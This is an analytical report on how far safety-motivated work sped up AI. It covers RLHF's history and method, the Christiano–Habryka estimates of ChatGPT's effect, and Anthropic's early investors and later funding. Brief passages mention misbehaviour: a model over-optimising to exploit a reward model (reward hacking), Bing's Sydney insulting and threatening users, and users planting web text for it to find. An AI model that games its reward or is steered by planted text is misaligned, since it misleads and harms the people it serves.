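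The safety-motivated researchers' best-known result may even have slowed the field a little. Kaplan and colleagues' advice to favour model size over data turned out to be wrong for large models, partly because they had based it on small ones. Rethink Priorities estimates that a lab using Chinchilla's proportions of model size to data could match GPT-3 with a third of the computation. The computing budgets of notable models were growing about 4.1-fold a year, so a threefold saving equals about nine months of growth. Labs that copied GPT-3's proportions missed this saving until 2022, but it is unclear how many of them followed the advice closely, or whether they would have found a better balance sooner without it.

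## Learning from human feedback, and the release of ChatGPT

GPT-3 wrote fluent text, but it often failed to do what people asked. When OpenAI's researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. It had learned to predict text from the internet, where a request like that could just as naturally be followed by more writing exercises as by a story.

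OpenAI's main remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety-motivated researchers developed it as a first step toward controlling more powerful AI, and OpenAI later used it in ChatGPT. In early 2023, several people publicly debated how much this had sped up AI. Unusually for this subject, they estimated the speedup in weeks and explained how they reached their estimates.

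### How the training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, the requests that users type. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.
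2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The model from the first stage wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO then adjusted the model so that its answers scored higher.

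The scores have an exact meaning. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the reward model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)).

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance, and a lead of two points an 88 percent chance.

If the third stage pushes too hard for high scores, the model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. For an answer with score *r*, the training maximises

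*r* − *β* ln(*π*/*π*₀),

where *π* is the probability that the model now gives to this answer, *π*₀ is the probability that the imitation-trained model gave it, and *β* sets the size of the penalty.

For the largest model, the third stage took less than 2 percent of the computation that had gone into GPT-3. Yet contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers in 85 percent of comparisons with GPT-3, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT's answers about 73 percent of the time when the alternative came from a model that had gone through only the imitation stage.

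### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on learning from human feedback, recounts its history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. Most machine-learning researchers he had talked to by then thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. He considered using simulated feedback, but Dario Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would make a stronger case.

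In the experiments that followed, people watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a network to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward for the program controlling the robot or playing the game. People had to judge less than 1 percent of what the program did. With about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

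Christiano and colleagues built on an existing idea. They cite a long line of studies going back to 2011 and say their method follows the same approach as two of them, from 2012 and 2014. Their contribution was to make the approach work with deep networks on much harder tasks. Three of the six authors, including Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind, so OpenAI's main rival knew the method from the start.

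Applying the method to language took longer. In mid-2017, Alec Radford helped Christiano try it on an LSTM, but the results didn't look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around then and in 2018 started a larger team to train language models this way. OpenAI first showed the result, on GPT-2, in September 2019, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and improved the method until it seemed ready for products. He left at the start of 2021, and others finished InstructGPT. On November 28, 2022, OpenAI gave programmers access to text-davinci-003, a language model trained with RLHF, and two days later it released ChatGPT.

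### Christiano's defence

By January 2023, some people in AI safety thought RLHF had done more to sell AI than to make it safe. Christiano answered that researchers had to build the simple version before they could study its failures or develop ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily judge.

He also doubted that RLHF had sped up AI much. He argued that it made little difference to what AI companies earned at the time, because imitation worked nearly as well and cruder tricks could fix many obvious problems. The more valuable RLHF became, the more likely it was that someone else would have developed it. He expected safety researchers to cause only a small part of AI progress by accident, since they are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up. He also thought that if nobody had used RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to catch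 up, cancelling much of the delay.

In a footnote added long afterwards, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

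One critic objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the work had no safety value either. Christiano replied that the main effect anyone has in science is to make things happen sooner. That is fair, but it applies to the harm as well as the good. He thinks his team's work moved safety research forward by years but commercial use by almost no time, because companies would have developed RLHF once they had a business need for it.

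OpenAI's experience suggests that a team starting work on RLHF in 2022 would have needed more than a few weeks. Christiano had hoped to get RLHF working on language models by the first half of 2018, but he later judged that schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic. A team starting in 2022 would have had much better models, but it would still have had to build the software, train contractors and learn from its mistakes. RLHF might have arrived a year later. How much this would have delayed a successful chatbot depends on whether imitation alone was good enough.

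### From $10 billion to weeks

Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, thought Christiano was badly wrong about this. He guessed, in the discussion under Christiano's essay, that ChatGPT had done as much for AI research as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He credited most of that effect to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

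Christiano called the figure unreasonable. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the success of transformers, the release of GPT-3 and much else. He thought that if each factor had an effect as large as the one Habryka proposed, the effects would add up to far more than the total variation in investment. He preferred to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward, and by how long.

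Habryka then worked through his estimate:

- He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion of this went to new companies and organisations, and the rest was spending inside firms such as Google and Microsoft.
- He guessed that investment varies by about 50 percent from year to year, and that successful products account for half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion.
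- ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8 to 20 percent of the part due to products. This seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product so far.

The discussion also revealed a flaw in the objection that such effects add up to too much. When causes are independent, their variances add, and a variance is the square of a typical effect. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred such causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure therefore leaves plenty of room for the other causes on Christiano's list.

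Christiano had not realised how much Habryka was counting as AI investment. Adding $10 billion to a total of $200 billion to $500 billion is a rise of 2 to 5 percent, an estimate he was probably happy to accept. He guessed that this rise would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought withholding ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

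Habryka weighted this money three to five times as heavily as other AI investment because he thought more of it would go directly into building AGI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. Taking both into account, he estimated 8 to 16 weeks, which he said was not enormously far from Christiano's answer.

Neither man published a calculation of the weeks, but the formula for a permanent rise in input, ln(1 + *f*)/*g*, provides a check. The last two columns below are this report's calculations and assume that the field's input doubles every year. The final column also assumes that the rise lasts one year and ends five years before AGI.

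| Estimate | Rise in input | Their guess | Permanent rise | One-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, every dollar equal | 2 to 5 percent | 1 to 2 weeks | 1.5 to 3.7 weeks | 4 to 10 hours |
| Habryka, money weighted 3 to 5 times | 6 to 25 percent | 8 to 16 weeks | 4 to 17 weeks | 12 to 49 hours |

Both guesses are about the right size if the rise is permanent. Christiano's is a little low, which might reflect faster growth or diminishing returns. Habryka's covers the upper part of the calculated range, as expected if he raised his guess to account for a worse race.

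Whether ChatGPT raised investment permanently or temporarily affects the estimate much more than the disagreement between the two men does. Habryka derived the $10 billion from a single year's investment. If spending then returned to its old path, even his largest weight gives a speedup of only about two days. A speedup of months would require ChatGPT to have kept investment higher year after year.

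The weight is hard to check. Habryka had guessed that a dollar spent on AGI research speeds up AGI ten times as much as a dollar spent on applications. If 5 percent of all AI investment was going to AGI research, a weight of three to five means that 37 to 69 percent of the money ChatGPT brought in went to AGI research. That is a large share, but it could be true of money going to OpenAI and its closest rivals.

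Another participant thought that Habryka had overestimated the size of the field. With salaries of $300,000 and two dollars of equipment for each dollar of pay, a large company investing $50 billion would have to hire about 55,000 people, when such companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees in total. This participant guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion between them. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies gives a total of $150 billion. Because this total is smaller, the same $10 billion raises ChatGPT's share to 6.7 percent and the unweighted gain to nearly five weeks.

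All these figures are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of its impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks by his estimate. Christiano would have credited it with much less.

### How much RLHF added

Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, because OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and because few ordinary people had noticed how good language models already were. He thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect. Habryka thought RLHF made it far easier to control what a chatbot says, including keeping it from making controversial statements, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

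A natural test is to compare text-davinci-003 with the model before it, text-davinci-002. OpenAI had trained the older model to imitate human-written answers and model answers that people had rated highly, without a reward model or PPO. Scale, a company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback, compared the two in *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*:

- With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2 percent of 250 Yelp reviews correctly as positive, negative or neutral. The older model got 91.6 percent.
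- Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30 percent higher than the older model and about matched the older model's result with examples.
- It could write rhyming verse on request, which the older model largely failed to do.
- Its summaries were about 65 percent longer. Asked for a single sentence, it wrote 42 words on average, against 23.

The newer model was much better at following a bare instruction but no better when the user knew how to write a good prompt. This supports Habryka's argument more than the small difference with examples suggests, because most of ChatGPT's users had never written a prompt before. Classification is also a poor test of what people want from a chatbot. In one dataset from Ouyang and colleagues, about 57 percent of the prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, and about 18 percent were for classification and question-answering. However,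 Scale had a business interest in human feedback, and OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models.

People who had used both text-davinci-002 and ChatGPT disagreed about when the big improvement came. One, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, thought it came with text-davinci-002. Another had found that model unimpressive in conversation and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

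The comparison also leaves out part of the effect of human feedback, because some of the answers that text-davinci-002 imitated were written by models and selected using people's ratings. The comparison therefore shows how much the reward model and PPO added, but not how well OpenAI would have done without collecting ratings. The 73 percent win rate in the InstructGPT study is a cleaner measure, since its imitation-only model learned from human-written answers. RLHF clearly produced better answers there, but people still preferred the simpler model's answer about a quarter of the time, and no one knows how many users the difference attracted.

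In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, began insulting and threatening people. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that this supported his side, because if Branwen was right, RLHF was the difference between a product that a company could sell and one that it couldn't. Another participant replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, and that much better results were possible even without RLHF. Sydney often repeated itself, and this participant did not see that problem in text-davinci-002 or Google's chatbot LaMDA, neither of which used RLHF.

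Sydney is weak evidence about RLHF because people were guessing at how it was trained, it ran on a different and more powerful model than ChatGPT, and it could search the web, where users planted text for it to find. It does show that a chatbot's average quality is a poor guide to its commercial value, because large companies care a great deal about its worst answers. One participant suggested that RLHF improves the worst answers more than the good ones.

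Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, seemed to be evidence for the opposite view. It impressed people and appeared to rely on prompts and imitating role-play. But nobody in the discussion knew whether the company had also used RLHF.

### Who else could have released a chatbot

Habryka said that no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up RLHF, except Anthropic, which he left out because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022. Irving had helped lead that work too, so Sparrow, like Anthropic's work, is poor evidence that people outside the original group would have developed the method.

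Christiano's best example of a replacement was John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano expected that he would have done the work on RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was worried about AI safety and might have held back if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

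If Schulman would have replaced Christiano, then Christiano personally changed little. But if both count as safety-motivated, that replacement doesn't reduce the effect of safety-motivated people as a group. The replacement argument is therefore stronger for individual researchers than for the group.

Habryka also pointed out that others had gone a long time without using RLHF. He said a year and a half passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but it was two and a half years, which helps his case. Christiano replied that OpenAI's underlying models had improved a lot in the meantime, so ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in much more than RLHF.

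The delay also depended on companies' willingness to release their chatbots. Google had LaMDA by early 2022, and Anthropic had an assistant trained with RLHF before the end of that year. Neither company had opened its chatbot to the general public when ChatGPT came out (whether Anthropic's work hurried OpenAI's release is a separate question). This supports Christiano's view that RLHF was not the only way to make a good chatbot. But it also makes OpenAI's decision to release one seem more important, since Google had the technology and was in no hurry to use it.

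### Conjecture's reply

In February 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, disputed the replacement argument in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (Conjecture, 2023). It argued that markets find good ideas quickly only when many well-informed people are competing to find them. Few researchers worked at the frontier before ChatGPT, and they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one of them could go unused for years.

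Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for several years before it spread. A critic in the discussion under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replied that labs had often talked about the idea, and that it became popular once models were good enough to benefit from it. If so, the delay in its spread had almost no effect on AI progress.

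RLHF supports Conjecture's argument better than chain-of-thought prompting does. Researchers had published the basic idea by 2012 and a version for deep networks in 2017, but almost nobody outside the original group used it on large language models before ChatGPT.

Conjecture's second argument was that early gains compound. It drew two exponential curves of AI progress, one with a "small" rise near the start, and that curve reached dangerous AI much sooner. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the rise was not small, since it equalled a third to a half of all the time left before catastrophe.

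Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of extra investment, and this grows by 20 percent a year, it becomes much more than $2 billion in ten years. It would become $12.4 billion, but the lead in time would not grow if the rest of the field grew at the same rate. Suppose the field starts with $100 billion. After ten years it reaches $619 billion without the discovery and $632 billion with it, so the discovery puts it 2 percent ahead, as it did at the start. At this growth rate, a 2 percent lead equals 5.7 weeks in both years.

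One participant wondered whether compounding might work if progress were hyperbolic, meaning that its growth rate itself rises as AI improves. Suppose that capability *C* grows at the rate *kC*², and that a discovery raises it at once by a fraction *f*. The time saved is

*f*/((1 + *f*)*kC*),

which is exactly how long the field would have taken to make the same gain by itself. So the head start still doesn't grow. But the same percentage gain saves twice as much time when *C* is half as large, because the field is then moving more slowly. Conjecture is right in this one respect, that on such a path an early improvement of 5 percent is worth more weeks than a later one.

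A head start can also shrink. Christiano suggested that making AI look a year more advanced in 2023 might bring AGI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training people and developing products would still take time. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at preliminary data from AI and other technologies. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress, which suggests that a head start neither grows nor shrinks. The dataset was small and probably incomplete, and one of the researchers warned that they had done no rigorous statistics.

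ChatGPT could still have raised the growth rate by bringing in investors and researchers who kept bringing in more. Conjecture mentioned such effects but drew its curves with the same growth rate with and without the early gain.

Its last argument was that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher makes the same excuse. Christiano offered rough numbers for this in the same discussion. He supposed that there is one safety researcher for every 10 to 100 AI researchers, and that each accidentally speeds up AI about a tenth as much as they would by working directly on capabilities. Together they would then add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the pace of research, which amounts to between four days and five weeks of extra progress over ten years.

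He acknowledged that many people in AI safety would put the accidental effect much higher, at 100 percent of what direct work would achieve or even ten times that. At 100 percent, the total speedup is between five weeks and a year. The best reason to think the average could be high is RLHF, a method that a few researchers produced and the whole industry adopted. But most safety research has had no commercial use, so RLHF is not a good guide to the average.

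### What later investment suggests

Soon after the exchange began, UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any consumer application before it. Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half, which brings his $10 billion figure to $15 billion.

Either sum was modest compared with later investments. Microsoft's further $10 billion investment in OpenAI, in January 2023, alone equalled Habryka's original estimate. Mistral, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines then raised more than $3 billion between them in their first large rounds. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were worth about $2.35 trillion, so selling half a percent of their shares would have raised nearly $12 billion.

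But much of this money was not due to ChatGPT. OpenAI was already talking to investors in October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which account for most of the $3 billion, raised their money nearly two years or more after its release, when investors had many newer models to judge by.

The total also matters less than how long the boom would otherwise have taken to start. Christiano expected people to notice how good language models were by the time OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect, ChatGPT started the boom fifteen weeks early. That would add $10 billion if the boom raised spending by about $35 billion a year, which looks quite possible given what followed.

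On that assumption, AGI would come at most 15 weeks sooner, and probably less, because the boom was only one of the things driving progress. Habryka's upper figure of 16 weeks would then be slightly too high, and Christiano's estimate of 1 to 4 weeks would be reasonable.

GPT-4 might not have had the same effect, though. Programmers had been able to use GPT-3 since 2020, but it caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did in late 2022. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 only to programmers, the public might have taken no more notice of it than of GPT-3. If nobody had released a popular chatbot for another year, Google's leaders might have stayed as cautious as before, and even Habryka's estimate could be too low.

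## Anthropic's first investors, 2021 to 2022

Most of the investors Anthropic named before ChatGPT's release came from the effective altruism movement or close to it. Yet Anthropic should have been much easier to finance than DeepMind or OpenAI, and Tallinn, who led its first round, says it was. Dario Amodei and his colleagues had already built GPT-3 when they left OpenAI and sought funding, while DeepMind's founders had nothing comparable to show in 2010. Anthropic could also sell shares, which OpenAI could not do in 2017.

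### The two rounds

Anthropic announced its Series A, a start-up's first large funding round, on May 28, 2021. The $124 million came from Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave of the company Infotech, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and others. The center is now called Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. At least eleven OpenAI employees had joined Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic planned to spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" into large AI systems that people could steer and understand, and Amodei expected to focus on research for the time being.

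The Series B followed in 2022 and raised $580 million, nearly five times as much as the first round, for a company of around 40 people. Bankman-Fried led it, and two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part. Tallinn, McClave and the centre invested again. FTX supplied about $500 million in exchange for non-voting shares. That was about 86 percent of the second round and 71 percent of the two rounds together.

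Anthropic said the new money would build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of models that need a lot of computing power. Like the grant to OpenAI, this money could still have sped up AI progress, because the same computers and engineers can make the next model more capable.

Another early investor became publicly known only in May 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had put his own money into Anthropic, according to unnamed people quoted in the Financial Times' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis emerges as early Anthropic investor*. The article gives no amount. Google's investment of billions of dollars was separate. If the report is right, Anthropic's founders could raise money even from the head of a rival lab, which slightly supports Tallinn's account. But Hassabis had spent years in the same small circle of people who expected AGI, so his investment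 is weak evidence of what an ordinary venture capitalist would have done.

The two rounds raised $704 million, far less than Anthropic raised later. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company has raised $141 billion in all and still has $131 billion of it. The two rounds account for half a percent of the total raised, but they equal about 7 percent of the roughly $10 billion Anthropic has spent.

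By the rule of thumb for single payments, $704 million brings AGI forward by about two and a half days if the field is spending $100 billion a year when AGI arrives. In an April 2026 interview on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold, Tallinn put current spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year. At that rate, the speedup is about six hours. Both estimates assume that nobody else would have provided the money. They also leave out any effect Anthropic had on its rivals, which could be far larger.

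### Displacing money "that doesn't care"

Tallinn said in April 2023 that his investment philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care", as quoted in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. A year later he told Manifold that he invests in AI companies to have a voice in them and to displace investors who don't worry about the risks. He added that his main constraint was to avoid speeding the companies up, and that he was therefore "always like a small investor".

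That description is hard to reconcile with the Series A, which he led. A lead investor usually negotiates the price and terms that the others accept, and its commitment can persuade them to join. Together, those others can invest more than the lead does.

He may still have invested only a small amount. A lead investor need not supply most of a round, and Semafor describes his investments as more than $100 million spread over more than 100 start-ups. Unless a very large part of that went to Anthropic, he supplied much less than $124 million. He was also a minor investor in DeepMind, so the description fits his DeepMind investment better.

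The aims also conflict. An investor who puts in $1 million can keep out at most about $1 million from uncaring investors and will have little influence, so displacing more money requires a larger investment. If the replacement argument is correct, a large investment does no harm, because the company would have had the same amount to spend anyway. Staying small is then only a precaution in case the argument is wrong. Tallinn took the larger role in a company's first round, the stage at which Howell's evidence on energy start-ups suggests the argument is least reliable.

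Even if other investors would have supplied the entire $124 million, the investment could still have added money to the field, because those investors may have backed other AI companies instead. If they put half of the money into other AI companies, the field gained $62 million. Tallinn's constraint was not to accelerate the companies he invested in, and an investor can meet it while still increasing total AI funding.

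He had doubts from the start. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was welcome but that "this is proliferation", because another competitor might speed up development. He discussed the decision at the time with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Tallinn argued for putting Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had once run Yudkowsky's institute, on Anthropic's board to represent his concerns. Tallinn did not want a seat himself. He explained on Manifold in 2026 that he saw it as a conflict of interest that would interfere with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded to reduce risks from AI and other technologies.

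In March 2023 that institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause their most advanced training for six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other labs Tallinn had funded signed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He complained that the labs worried in private but avoided public steps that would address the problem.

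Tallinn was judging the value of having a voice. He did not say that his money had sped up AI, and he still considered Anthropic by far the most safety-conscious lab he had seen. He said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had waited because of safety concerns. If less patient investors would have pushed for an earlier release, his money may have slowed Anthropic a little. But he doubted whether Anthropic, or anyone else, should be building such systems.

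### Would venture capitalists have paid in 2021?

Tallinn defended his investment again in 2025, after Remmelt Ellen published the essay that called Amodei's circle "moderate accelerationists". Ellen blamed the safety community for funding Anthropic and recommending that engineers work there. He had at first listed Bankman-Fried among the initial investors, but Tallinn pointed out that FTX bought its shares later, when the company was already making good progress.

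Tallinn mainly answered that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He wrote that in most of the worlds where he had not invested, venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they funded several other companies started by former OpenAI staff. Ellen replied that Anthropic would probably have had a harder time starting up if Tallinn and Moskovitz had both refused. Tallinn was certain that it would not have, and thought the founders would have raised an equivalent amount, "perhaps even at a better valuation".

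That last remark implies that the safety-motivated investors got a discount. If venture capitalists had valued Anthropic 25 percent higher, for example, the founders could have sold the same shares for $155 million. The company would have started with $31 million more, so the safety-motivated investors would have sped it up slightly by refusing to invest. Or the founders could have raised the same $124 million and kept more of the company, which would have made them richer without changing the research.

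Anthropic may have accepted a worse price because, according to Tallinn, it did not want the profit motive of venture capital to play a big part in its early strategy. This fits with its first two announcements, neither of which names a venture capital firm. But that absence would be just as likely if venture firms had declined to invest in a research company with no product.

The comparison with other OpenAI offshoots also shows little about fundraising in the spring of 2021, because the best-known examples, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, raised their first billions well after ChatGPT's release. The founders' record is better evidence. By that spring, programmers had been using GPT-3 for almost a year, and Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019. With that record, the founders could probably have raised $124 million somewhere, though perhaps with more pressure to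 sell something soon.

Ellen came to hold much the same view. He accepted that by 2021 venture capitalists were probably interested enough for Anthropic to raise a few hundred million dollars. That is more than the first round raised but may be less than the second, and neither man discussed whether anyone but Bankman-Fried would have paid $500 million for non-voting shares in a company of 40 people.

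Tallinn conceded that pointing to "aligned" investors had plausibly helped Anthropic make its first hires, although he was unsure. That help may matter more than the money. A researcher who feared AI and was deciding whether to join would have learned more from seeing Tallinn and Moskovitz among the investors than from seeing an ordinary venture fund. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI raised the same question of whether a funder's name helped with recruitment, and in neither case is there a survey of early employees to settle it.

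Ellen argued that investing in a company also publicly endorses it, and makes it socially harder for the investor to criticise the company later. He suggested that Tallinn publish his concerns about a start-up before investing, so that engineers considering applying could read them. Tallinn agreed about the endorsement and said that it had made him hesitate. But when he tried to imagine a world in which he had declined to invest, it did not look obviously better to him.

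The rest of Tallinn's defence concerns what he does with the profits. He described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and observed that his donations are needed most if AI moves fastest, which is also when his shares would be worth most. Ellen noted that grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of his main channels for giving, had grown from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Those figures exclude about half of his giving.

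Tallinn acknowledged a practical weakness in the policy. He could not easily sell shares in a private company, so if dangerous AI arrived within a few years, the money might come too late. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should make selling easier. The donations don't change how much the investment sped up AI, though the good they do may make up for the speedup.

### One refusal and many

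Wei Dai, a computer scientist who proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin and is well known in AI safety circles, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans or its views on safety, or to take part in something he thought made human extinction more likely. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

None of these reasons depends on whether his refusal slowed Anthropic down, and it almost certainly didn't. But Tallinn took the example as a fair challenge to his own reasoning. Each investor in a group can be right that somebody else would have stepped in, even though the group as a whole made a large difference.

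Suppose that a round needs *R*, that investors outside the safety community would supply up to *V*, and that *n* investors inside it each offer *c*. If *k* of them refuse, the round falls short by

*R* − *V* − (*n* − *k*)*c*,

or by nothing if this is negative. Take a round of $124 million, $60 million available from outsiders, and ten insiders offering $10 million each. Together they offer $160 million, so one refusal changes nothing, and neither do three. The fourth leaves the round $4 million short. If all ten refuse, it is short by $64 million, more than half. Each of the ten could truthfully have said that his own money was replaceable.

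If outsiders would have supplied the whole $124 million, however, even a unanimous refusal would not have left a shortfall. Tallinn believes this was the case in 2021, and Ellen largely came to agree. The case for a united refusal therefore has to rest on the second round or on people, rather than on the money in the first round.

Ellen thought people mattered more than money. He argued that Anthropic could have lost a large part of its support base if the wider community had withheld support because the company might speed up a rival. Engineers who trusted that community might have stayed away, and they would have been harder to replace than money because few people had trained models on that scale. He acknowledged that withholding support would have alienated the founders, and that the community would have given up its influence over Anthropic and any profits. He still thought coordinating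 against another company building AGI would have been better.

Tallinn said the criticism was fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT), which, roughly, advises people to choose as if they were deciding for everyone who reasons as they do. He was using the term loosely, to mean judging policies for people like himself instead of single acts, and he noted that Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had followed policies similar to his. Dai said he had based his own refusal on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics, not FDT. He is unsure how to apply such theories in practice, and suspects that people differ too much in their values, attitude to risk and views on AI for one person's decision to settle another's.

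Ellen's proposal does not need the theory, because these investors could have talked to each other. Yudkowsky's institute had introduced Tallinn to Amodei years earlier. By Ellen's account, Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest, and Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. People this closely connected could have agreed to stay out, though the same ties made that unlikely.

Such an agreement would also have had to include Bankman-Fried, who had by far the most money to offer. He did not take part in the first round or, as far as anyone has reported, in the conversations about it. If he had broken the agreement, his $500 million alone would have equaled four Series A rounds.

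### After FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Anthropic lost its largest investor overnight, which looks like a natural test of the replacement argument.

New money came quickly. By April 2023, Semafor could report that Google had recently invested $300 million. Amazon followed, and its filings record $8 billion of convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists later rounds, and Anthropic (2026) announced the largest of them in May 2026. Some of the main sums are these:

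| Date | Main investors | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Tallinn and others | $124 million |
| 2022 | FTX and others | $580 million |
| By April 2023 | Google | $300 million |
| 2023 to 2025 | Amazon | $8 billion |
| September 2025 | ICONIQ and others | $13 billion |
| February 2026 | GIC, Coatue and others | $30 billion |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia and others | $65 billion |

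The May 2026 round was 92 times the size of the first two combined, and ordinary investment firms led it. From 2023 on, Anthropic did not depend on people who shared its founders' fears.

But FTX's collapse is a poor test for the earlier years, because OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing. ChatGPT alarmed Google and gave it a new reason to own part of a company that could build a competing chatbot and would buy computing power from Google. Nobody can tell from these events whether Google or anyone else would have invested on the same scale if FTX had collapsed a year earlier.

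Anthropic also kept the $500 million from FTX and everything it had paid for. The bankruptcy removed only a possible source of future money, so it does not test how Anthropic would have fared without FTX's investment. When Google invested in early 2023, Anthropic already had a trained team and a working assistant, both of which the first two rounds had financed. Citing Google's interest as evidence that those rounds were replaceable is therefore circular, like the argument about OpenAI's donors and the investors who came after ChatGPT.

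A better counterfactual is that Bankman-Fried says no in 2022. Anthropic would have had the other $80 million of the second round and whatever remained of the first. It might have raised more from a venture firm or a cloud company, or it might have trained smaller models for most of a year until the boom began. Even training smaller models would have directly slowed the field only a little, because Anthropic was probably not ahead of OpenAI in 2022. Any effect must have come mostly through Anthropic's influence on the other labs.

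The sale of FTX's shares is further evidence of how much investor demand had grown by then. An attempt to sell them in June 2023 fell through (CoinDesk, 2024). In March 2024 the bankruptcy estate agreed to sell about two-thirds of its 8 percent stake to 24 buyers for $884 million. The Block reports that a company owned by Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund bought $500 million worth, the trading firm Jane Street $100 million and funds managed by Fidelity $50 million. The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares in June 2024 for $452 million, and the largest buyer was the venture fund G Squared, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*.

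Both sales were at $30 a share. FTX had paid about $11, so the estate received nearly 2.7 times the original price. None of that money went to Anthropic, because the buyers were paying for existing shares. Under Tallinn's policy, the profit might have been donated to AI safety, but the estate donated none of it because it was raising money to repay FTX's creditors.

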